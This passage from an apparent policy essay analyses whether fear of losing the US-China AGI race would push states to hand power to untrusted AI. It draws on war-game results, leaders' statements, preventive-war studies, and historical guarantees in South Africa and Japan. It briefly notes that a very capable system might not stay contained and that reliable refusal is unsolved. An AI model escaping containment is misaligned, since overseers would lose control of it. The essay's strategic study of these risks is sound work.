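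Players who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a real advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players often suggested more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

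This is decent evidence that beliefs about coming second shape what people recommend, as both models predict, but it doesn't prove that the beliefs came before the recommendations. Players who already distrusted China may have been more inclined to believe that a lead could be decisive, and everyone was told in the scenario that China was racing. The players also had only two hours and nothing of their own at stake.

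Still, part of their disagreement was factual. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. If it wouldn't, some of the most aggressive advice loses its basis.

### What leaders say about losing

American leaders talk about a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a competition for global dominance whose winner will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. Earlier that year, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

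*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a New York Times report of 14 September 2026. He added that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. His declaration fits the assumption that only first place counts, but he doesn't sound as if he expects to lose.

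Chinese leaders also treat AI as a matter of national strength. In October 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI was important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told it that China had to face up to its gaps and become self-reliant in AI. But he emphasised practical applications and said that AI brought unprecedented risks. That July Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation as the remedy.

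None of these statements describes what would happen to the country that came second. Politicians also have reasons other than fear to talk up a race, such as winning support for spending or lighter regulation. The American and Chinese governments have also kept talking. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

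### Would states go to war over AGI?

If losing the race to AGI meant subjugation, a state that was falling behind might attack its rival before the rival built it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for such a war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They found war more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one, so the leading state might be the more dangerous one.

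Nuclear weapons are a major reason for doubt. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

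If Fearon is right, China and the United States have much less to fear from coming second than Tan's model assumes. They might lose markets and influence, but not their independence. This is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and it matters less if leaders don't believe it. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers think AGI can do, so even a false belief that a rival is about to neutralise their weapons could prompt an attack.

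Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful about preventive war, for more practical reasons. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to halt research that looks harmless would be an extraordinary step. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

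Leaders' complacency about superintelligence makes war over it less likely, but it may also keep them from taking its dangers seriously enough to test it properly.

### Who is racing, and who has slowed

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese officials don't publicly talk or behave as if they were trying to get there first. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States have created almost all the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears falling behind.

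At a meeting of lawmakers and experts described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), panellists also warned against calling the AI competition between the United States and China a simple or symmetric race, because China puts more emphasis on spreading AI through its economy. American policy has been inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has let China buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. The US government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it believed that losing would be fatal.

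This evidence has limits. A secret programme would look much the same from outside, and China may be holding back partly because it lacks chips. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China could start racing if it came to believe the United States was racing. In the models, each side's estimate of *h* would then fall towards zero because of what the other says about it.

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, offers the clearest recent case of an AI developer slowing down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

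Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic is also a company, not a state, and it remains near the front. A short pause fits Tan's model quite well, because he expects a leader to be careful when it is confident that nobody is about to overtake it.

It also fits an argument for racing that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He argued that the United States should build up a lead so that it could give up part of it for safety when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would want to do this. Anthropic has now given up a little of its own lead for safety, but nobody knows whether a government would do the same, or whether a company would if a rival were only days behind.

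### Building AI and handing it power

A state that races to build AI spends more, tests less and removes regulations. Reckless AI empowerment is a separate step, in which a state hands power to a system it can't vouch for, letting it choose targets, command forces or act freely on important networks.

Tan's model treats building AGI and deploying it as one step, in which a country takes on the whole risk at once. In practice, a government could build the system first and keep it away from weapons and networks while running more tests. Being first to build would then give the government time to be careful. But this separation might not last, because a government that had rushed to build AGI out of fear would want to use it, and a very capable system might not stay contained.

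There is reasonable evidence that competition speeds up AI development and weakens caution. The Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. Tan mentions that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team working on the safety of superintelligent systems, after both of the team's leaders had left. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that companies are already cutting corners. Some of this comes from ordinary commercial rivalry, though, and would probably continue even if China had no AI industry.

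It is much harder to find a state that has handed power to an AI it distrusted because it feared losing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automatic control of nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. The Soviet Union built this system in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Yet by most accounts, it still left the final decision to officers in a protected bunker. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

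The Two Moonshots exercise suggests the same. RAND's summary mentions money, energy rules and data for AI companies, but nothing about putting an AI system in command. But the scenario was about a race to build AGI, so players had little reason to bring it up. An exercise about a losing war might have had a different result.

### Desperation or ambition?

Tan describes second place as a loss of sovereignty, but in his equations the follower loses nothing if the leader's AGI works. It only misses the prize. We can add the missing loss and call it *K*. With no prize-sharing, the advantage of going first is then

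π(*V* + *K*) − *I*.

A state's decision to race depends equally on what it would gain by winning and what it would lose by coming second. An ambitious state that would gain 30 will race as hard as a desperate one that would gain 10 but fears losing 20. If both believed a promise that the loser would be safe, only the desperate state would have less reason to race.

| State | Gain from coming first | Loss from coming second | Advantage of going first | Advantage after the promise |
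| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious | 30 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Desperate | 10 | 20 | 14 | −2 |

Racing alone therefore doesn't show whether a state is desperate, so we have to look at what its leaders say and what they are prepared to give up. Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead, and US willingness to sell chips to China, look more like ambition mixed with ordinary worry than desperation. Xi's talk of gaps and Li's fear of exclusion are closer to a fear of decline, but China has not so far responded with an all-out race.

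On present evidence, competition pushes states and companies to build AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would, but there is little sign that any state has given power to an AI system it distrusts because it can't bear to come second. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because no government has yet had good reason to believe it was about to lose such a race permanently. Offering the leaders exile would not change their calculation, just as it would not in the case of preventive war.

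## What could relieve the desperation that exile cannot?

A promise can relieve a leader's fear only if it protects what he is afraid of losing. In the earlier worked example, the leader who fears for his group loses 85 by conceding, and 60 of that is harm to his followers. If his opponents made the followers safe enough to cut that harm to 30, he would lose only 55 by conceding. Gambling on an untrusted AI loses him 60 on average, so he would concede even without an offer of exile.

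South Africa's white officials received a guarantee of this kind in the early 1990s, and Japan received something close to one for its emperor in August 1945. No state has yet received a guarantee against what a rival might do with advanced AI, though several researchers have tried to design one.

### South Africa's sunset clauses

Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority governed a black majority that could not vote in national elections. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk of the National Party lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela. Talks on a new constitution deadlocked in May 1992. The ANC withdrew its latest compromise and planned a campaign of mass action to pressure the National Party, according to South African History Online.

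De Klerk had little to fear from majority rule, but the white people who staffed the state could expect to lose their jobs, and some soldiers and policemen had tortured or killed the government's opponents. That year Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ally of Mandela, published a plan for winning over these state employees.

Dixon (1992) quotes its main proposals in *Winning democracy in South Africa*. The new constitution would oblige the majority to share power for a fixed number of years, under what Slovo called a "sunset clause". Parties would get seats in the executive in proportion to their votes, but the smaller ones could not paralyse it. Civil servants, police and soldiers would keep their existing contracts or receive compensation for retiring. The Independent reported that Slovo also proposed amnesties where necessary.

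Slovo expected the ANC to win any free election and then to find the army, the police, the courts and the economy in the same hands as before. For a while, the people in control of them could do enormous damage. He wanted to reduce the number of people who might support a counter-revolution, and said this mattered more than calming the minority's fears. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

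Many in the movement were appalled. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, said that by keeping the old forces the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". He argued that leniency had emboldened every repressive army that democrats had ever coddled. But the leadership largely sided with Slovo. The ANC's *Negotiations* (1992), a strategy that its national executive adopted that November, warned that opponents of democracy would easily recruit officials and soldiers for whom the change was entirely bad. The ANC was therefore willing to discuss job security, redundancy pay and a general amnesty.

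| Fear | Guarantee | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing all political influence | Cabinet posts for any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats, until 1999 | Six National Party ministers, with de Klerk as second deputy president |
| Losing jobs and pensions | Protection in the interim constitution of 1993 | Most officials stayed or retired with a pension |
| Prosecution | Amnesty for political crimes, under a law of 1995 | Applicants had to confess fully, and most failed |

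The details of the cabinet come from Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord*. The government and the ANC also worked out a draft clause on 23 November 1993 to protect the pensions of ministers and members of parliament (We the People SA, 1993). Amnesty was narrower than some had hoped. In *Du Toit v Minister for Safety and Security and Another* (2009), the Constitutional Court of South Africa decided that it did not entitle a former policeman to his old job.

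These guarantees probably did not persuade the National Party to give up power. De Klerk had opened negotiations more than two years before Slovo's paper, and in March 1992 about 69% of white voters had backed him in a referendum. The government had wanted much more than Slovo offered, including permanent power-sharing. It settled for less because its position was getting worse. The ANC thought de Klerk was losing the loyalty of the civil service and of parts of the security forces, although it admitted that it could not defeat him militarily. It told its negotiators that they would seldom gain more in talks than they could win on the ground.

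The guarantees probably did more for the people below de Klerk, who could have wrecked the agreement after he signed it. White extremists set off bombs in the days before the April 1994 election, but the army did not join them. We can't tell how many officers would have behaved differently without their pensions, since some were simply obeying orders and others could see that a coup would fail.

White officials had good reason to believe the ANC's promises, because the new government needed these officials and they could still obstruct it. The promises also only had to hold until people had seen what majority rule was like. The National Party left the government in 1996, three years before it had to, and its supporters kept their votes and property. The Alawites in Syria had no comparable guarantee, and by the time they needed one, they no longer had an army to enforce it.

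### Japan's last condition

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender its armed forces unconditionally and promised to punish war criminals. It did not mention the emperor. An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union, which Japan had hoped would mediate, declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day, a few hours before the second bomb hit Nagasaki.

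The six men who directed Japan's war met that morning and split evenly. Three would accept the declaration if the emperor kept his position. The war minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more conditions: little or no occupation, disarmament by Japan's own officers, and Japanese courts for Japanese war criminals. That last condition might have saved several leaders from being hanged. Early on 10 August Emperor Hirohito settled the argument in favour of the single condition about the throne.

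The leaders had therefore given up the demand that would have protected them and kept the one that protected the monarchy. Hirohito's own safety was also at stake, since many Americans wanted to put him on trial. But the Japanese government's note asked to preserve his "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler, which went well beyond sparing his life.

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, replied on 11 August without saying yes or no. He wrote that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander, and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their form of government by their "freely expressed will". An earlier draft, which Byrnes (1945) sent to the American ambassador in China, required the emperor to sign the surrender terms in person. Britain thought this unwise. The final text ("The World and Japan" Database, 1945) asked him only to authorise his government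 and high command to sign.

Each side could read the reply as it wished. An Associated Press story on Papers Past reported that the Allies would accept Japan's surrender if their commanders could rule through the emperor. Japan's foreign ministry softened the words "subject to" in its translation, while army officers translated them much more harshly and demanded that the war continue. The cabinet agreed on 14 August to surrender, but only after Hirohito urged it to, according to ibiblio's *Japan Surrenders*. That evening President Truman announced that Japan had accepted without qualification, in a statement that Australia's diplomats cabled home (*Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs*, 1945).

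The Americans had not legally bound themselves to anything. In the U.S. Department of State's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945), Washington told him that relations with Japan rested on unconditional surrender, not a contract. Hirohito nevertheless reigned until he died in 1989, with no political power after 1947. MacArthur kept him because he was useful, and warned in January 1946 that trying the emperor might require keeping a million soldiers in Japan.

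Historians disagree about what made Japan surrender. Sadao Asada gave most weight to the atomic bombs, which he thought let the leaders who wanted peace overcome the army. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued that the Soviet attack mattered more because it ended the hope of a mediated peace. Hirohito's statements support both views. He mentioned the bomb in his broadcast to the public on 15 August, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet Union and not the bomb.

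Under either explanation, a promise to preserve the throne probably would not have ended the war by itself. In July Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised surrender on the sole condition that the imperial house survive, and Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori rejected the advice. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), treats that exchange as strong evidence that such an offer would have failed. But nobody had made the offer, because Truman and Byrnes had deleted a sentence in a draft of the Potsdam Declaration about keeping the monarchy. An explicit promise might have helped those who wanted peace. Most likely, the bombs and the Soviet attack made Japan's leaders willing to surrender, and the emperor's position then decided whether they could agree on it and whether the army would obey.

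### Can a symbolic concession reach a leader who refuses on principle?

Anami Korechika, the war minister, argued against surrender until Hirohito gave his final decision. He could have brought down the cabinet by resigning, and younger officers wanted him to lead a coup. After the decision, he refused to join them. He signed the surrender document with the other ministers and killed himself early the next morning. The officers had occupied the palace grounds without him during the night, but their revolt collapsed within hours.

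Anami changed his behaviour because the emperor, in whose name he had been fighting, ordered him to. An offer of comfortable exile would not have changed his mind. He might not have obeyed the order if the Allies had announced that they would abolish the throne, so a concession can lead someone like him at least to stop obstructing peace.

But Japan's case was unusually favourable. Its leaders gave up an empire and an army to keep one institution, which the Allies could leave alone without losing anything they badly wanted. Hitler's sacred cause was conquest and racial murder, which no enemy could have granted him. Anami also had someone above him who could release him from his duty, but Hitler and Solano López did not, and neither do most rulers.

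The experiments on sacred values suggest the same thing, although in them the other side made a symbolic sacrifice, while the Allies only refrained from attacking something sacred to Japan. Neither gesture would help a leader who regards surrender itself as the betrayal.

### Promising not to trample a rival

A state that fears national decline needs a promise from the rival that is overtaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They use the term "trampling" for using such an advantage to end another country's independence. Their main concern is preventive war, but they add that frightened governments might also develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up.

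They discuss two ways to make a promise believable. Costly signals involve some expense or penalty, which either reveals what a government wants or gives it a reason to keep its word. Foreclosure guarantees make the harmful act very difficult or impossible, so nobody has to rely on the government's good intentions.

Many expensive signals would fail to reassure rivals. The United States could spend a fortune simply to show goodwill, but a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would spend as much, because it has even more to gain than a sincere one from avoiding a preventive war while it is still vulnerable. To be credible, a signal has to penalize only a government that breaks its promise.

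Patell and Guest suggest several measures, most of which would need a great deal more work:

- The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. The wording would need care, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.
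- Engineers could build "active shields", weapons that work only after an enemy attacks or that switch themselves off outside an agreed area. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could fool the weapons into firing, and that the United States had no secret stock of ordinary ones.

The first of two obstacles is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. If an aggressive government would gain *V* by dominating its rivals and lose *m* as a penalty, it keeps its promise only when *m* is at least as large as *V*. Suppose the penalty is the loss of chips abroad worth 100, and the gain is 80. The government then keeps its promise. If AI raises the value of dominance to 800, losing the chips no longer deters the government, which might also be able to take them back by force. Foreign opinion would matter less too, and American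 voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

The second obstacle is the type shift problem, which is that intentions may change once a government has the power. A new president may take office, or the same one may find domination more tempting when it becomes easy. Let *p* be the chance of such a change, *c* the cost to the rival of fighting now, and *L* its loss if the United States tramples it later. The rival holds back only if

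*p* ≤ *c* / *L*.

If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a 20% chance that American intentions will turn hostile. That is not a large margin for a promise that has to last through several elections.

Real governments would be less certain than this about what AI can do, which reduces the danger. Suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it first. The danger is then a quarter as large, so the rival can tolerate an 80% chance of hostile intentions before it prefers war. Patell and Guest think that restraint could work under realistic uncertainty but would be hard to make credible to a state that was sure of losing. Such a state is also the most likely to gamble.

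Foreclosure guarantees avoid the question of motives but raise technical questions. One idea is to train AI systems to refuse any request that would violate another country's sovereignty. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make systems refuse reliably, and that rivals would also have to rule out secret data centres and less scrupulous successor systems. The United States could hardly offer its AI's good behaviour as a guarantee if it could not vouch for that AI itself.

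### Making second place survivable

A state can also reduce its fear of losing without trusting its rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. The name recalls nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike and still retaliate. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' fast-changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

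Tan's prize-sharing proposal also makes second place less painful, but the loser has to trust the winner to share. Rideout depends instead on what the loser can do for itself.

The earlier racing example gives an idea of how much this might achieve. The desperate state there gains 10 by coming first and loses 20 by coming second, so going first is better for it by 14. If it expects its rival to race whatever happens, defences would have to reduce the 20 to below 2.5 before it stopped wanting to go first, which would be very hard for any defence to achieve. Less is needed if it thinks its rival may hold back and that a catastrophe would cost it 100. Without defences, it would have to be 70% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. With defences that only halve the loss from coming second, it would have to be just 30% sure. Resilience and a little trust therefore work much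 better together than either does alone.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. He says there is too little trust for such promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on protecting infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that neither country ever faces a single moment of defeat. That would be reassuring, but it isn't certain. Patell and Guest point out that a small early lead might grow quickly if AI helps to build better AI.

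Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose nearly the opposite in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want states to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project also wants countries to be able to destroy one another's computing power, and would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, so both would be permanently on edge.

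His objection is persuasive for two large nuclear powers, but Hendrycks and his co-authors have a point about data centres. If the leading country makes its AI projects impossible to disrupt, a desperate rival loses its last means of stopping them and may become more reckless. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear forces carries much less of that risk, because it makes defeat less frightening without making anyone else more vulnerable. A country that is behind can protect these too if it has the money, but many don't.

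### How these promises compare with exile

Leaders don't need to be certain that any of these promises will be kept. In the first worked example, the leader who fears for himself accepts exile if he thinks the chance that his hosts will keep their word is above about 42%. Suppose a rival's promise would reduce the loss of the leader who fears national decline by 50 if the rival kept it and by nothing otherwise. That leader concedes if he thinks the chance that the rival will keep it is above 50%. The two thresholds are close, but it is much harder to be that confident in a rival than in the hosts.

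| Promise | What it protects | Who could break it | Reason to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exile | One leader and his family | The host government | It is cheap, and other rulers are watching |
| South Africa's guarantees | Officials, soldiers and a minority party | The ANC | It needed the officials, who could still obstruct it |
| The emperor's position | An institution | The United States | It needed him to keep order |
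| American restraint over AI | Other countries' survival | The United States | Penalties and technical limits, while they last |

Hosts sometimes break promises of exile, as Nigeria did with Charles Taylor, but they rarely gain much from it. In South Africa and Japan, the stronger side kept its word largely because it still needed the people it had reassured. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might need nobody, especially if machines did the work of soldiers and officials. Its promise is therefore the least credible of the four, and that promise has to protect by far the most people.

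### Where no promise would help

Some leaders, most clearly Hitler, want things that their enemies cannot give. Others, such as the men who ran the Nazi death camps, belong to groups whose crimes are too great for any victor to pardon. A ruler who wrongly believes he is winning, as Maduro seems to have done, sees no need for protection in defeat. Offers of protection also would not restrain an ambitious state, which races for gain.

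The only dependable protection against actors like these is to prevent them from ever controlling a dangerous AI system. Developers can guard their models against theft, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and suppliers can refuse to serve a regime that is losing a war. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks et al.) includes this kind of nonproliferation. It could work against a terrorist group or a small dictatorship that depends on imports, but not against the United States or China, which build their own systems.

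Treaties could in principle limit what large powers do with AI, but inspectors would struggle to enforce them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI often look identical, so checking one means prying into the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND researchers have since recommended that the United States build technology to verify possible agreements.

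Denial can also create the fear it is meant to contain, as the American oil embargo did in Japan in 1941. A country that lost access to AI chips might react the same way if it thought its future depended on them. Controls are less likely to have this effect if they cover only the most dangerous systems and leave the country free to buy AI for its hospitals and factories, though the two are hard to separate when AI is general-purpose.

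The timing of such controls also matters. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. De Klerk had them dismantled by 1991, while his government was still firmly in control and nearly three years before it gave up power. A frightened government in its last weeks would have been much harder to persuade to do the same.
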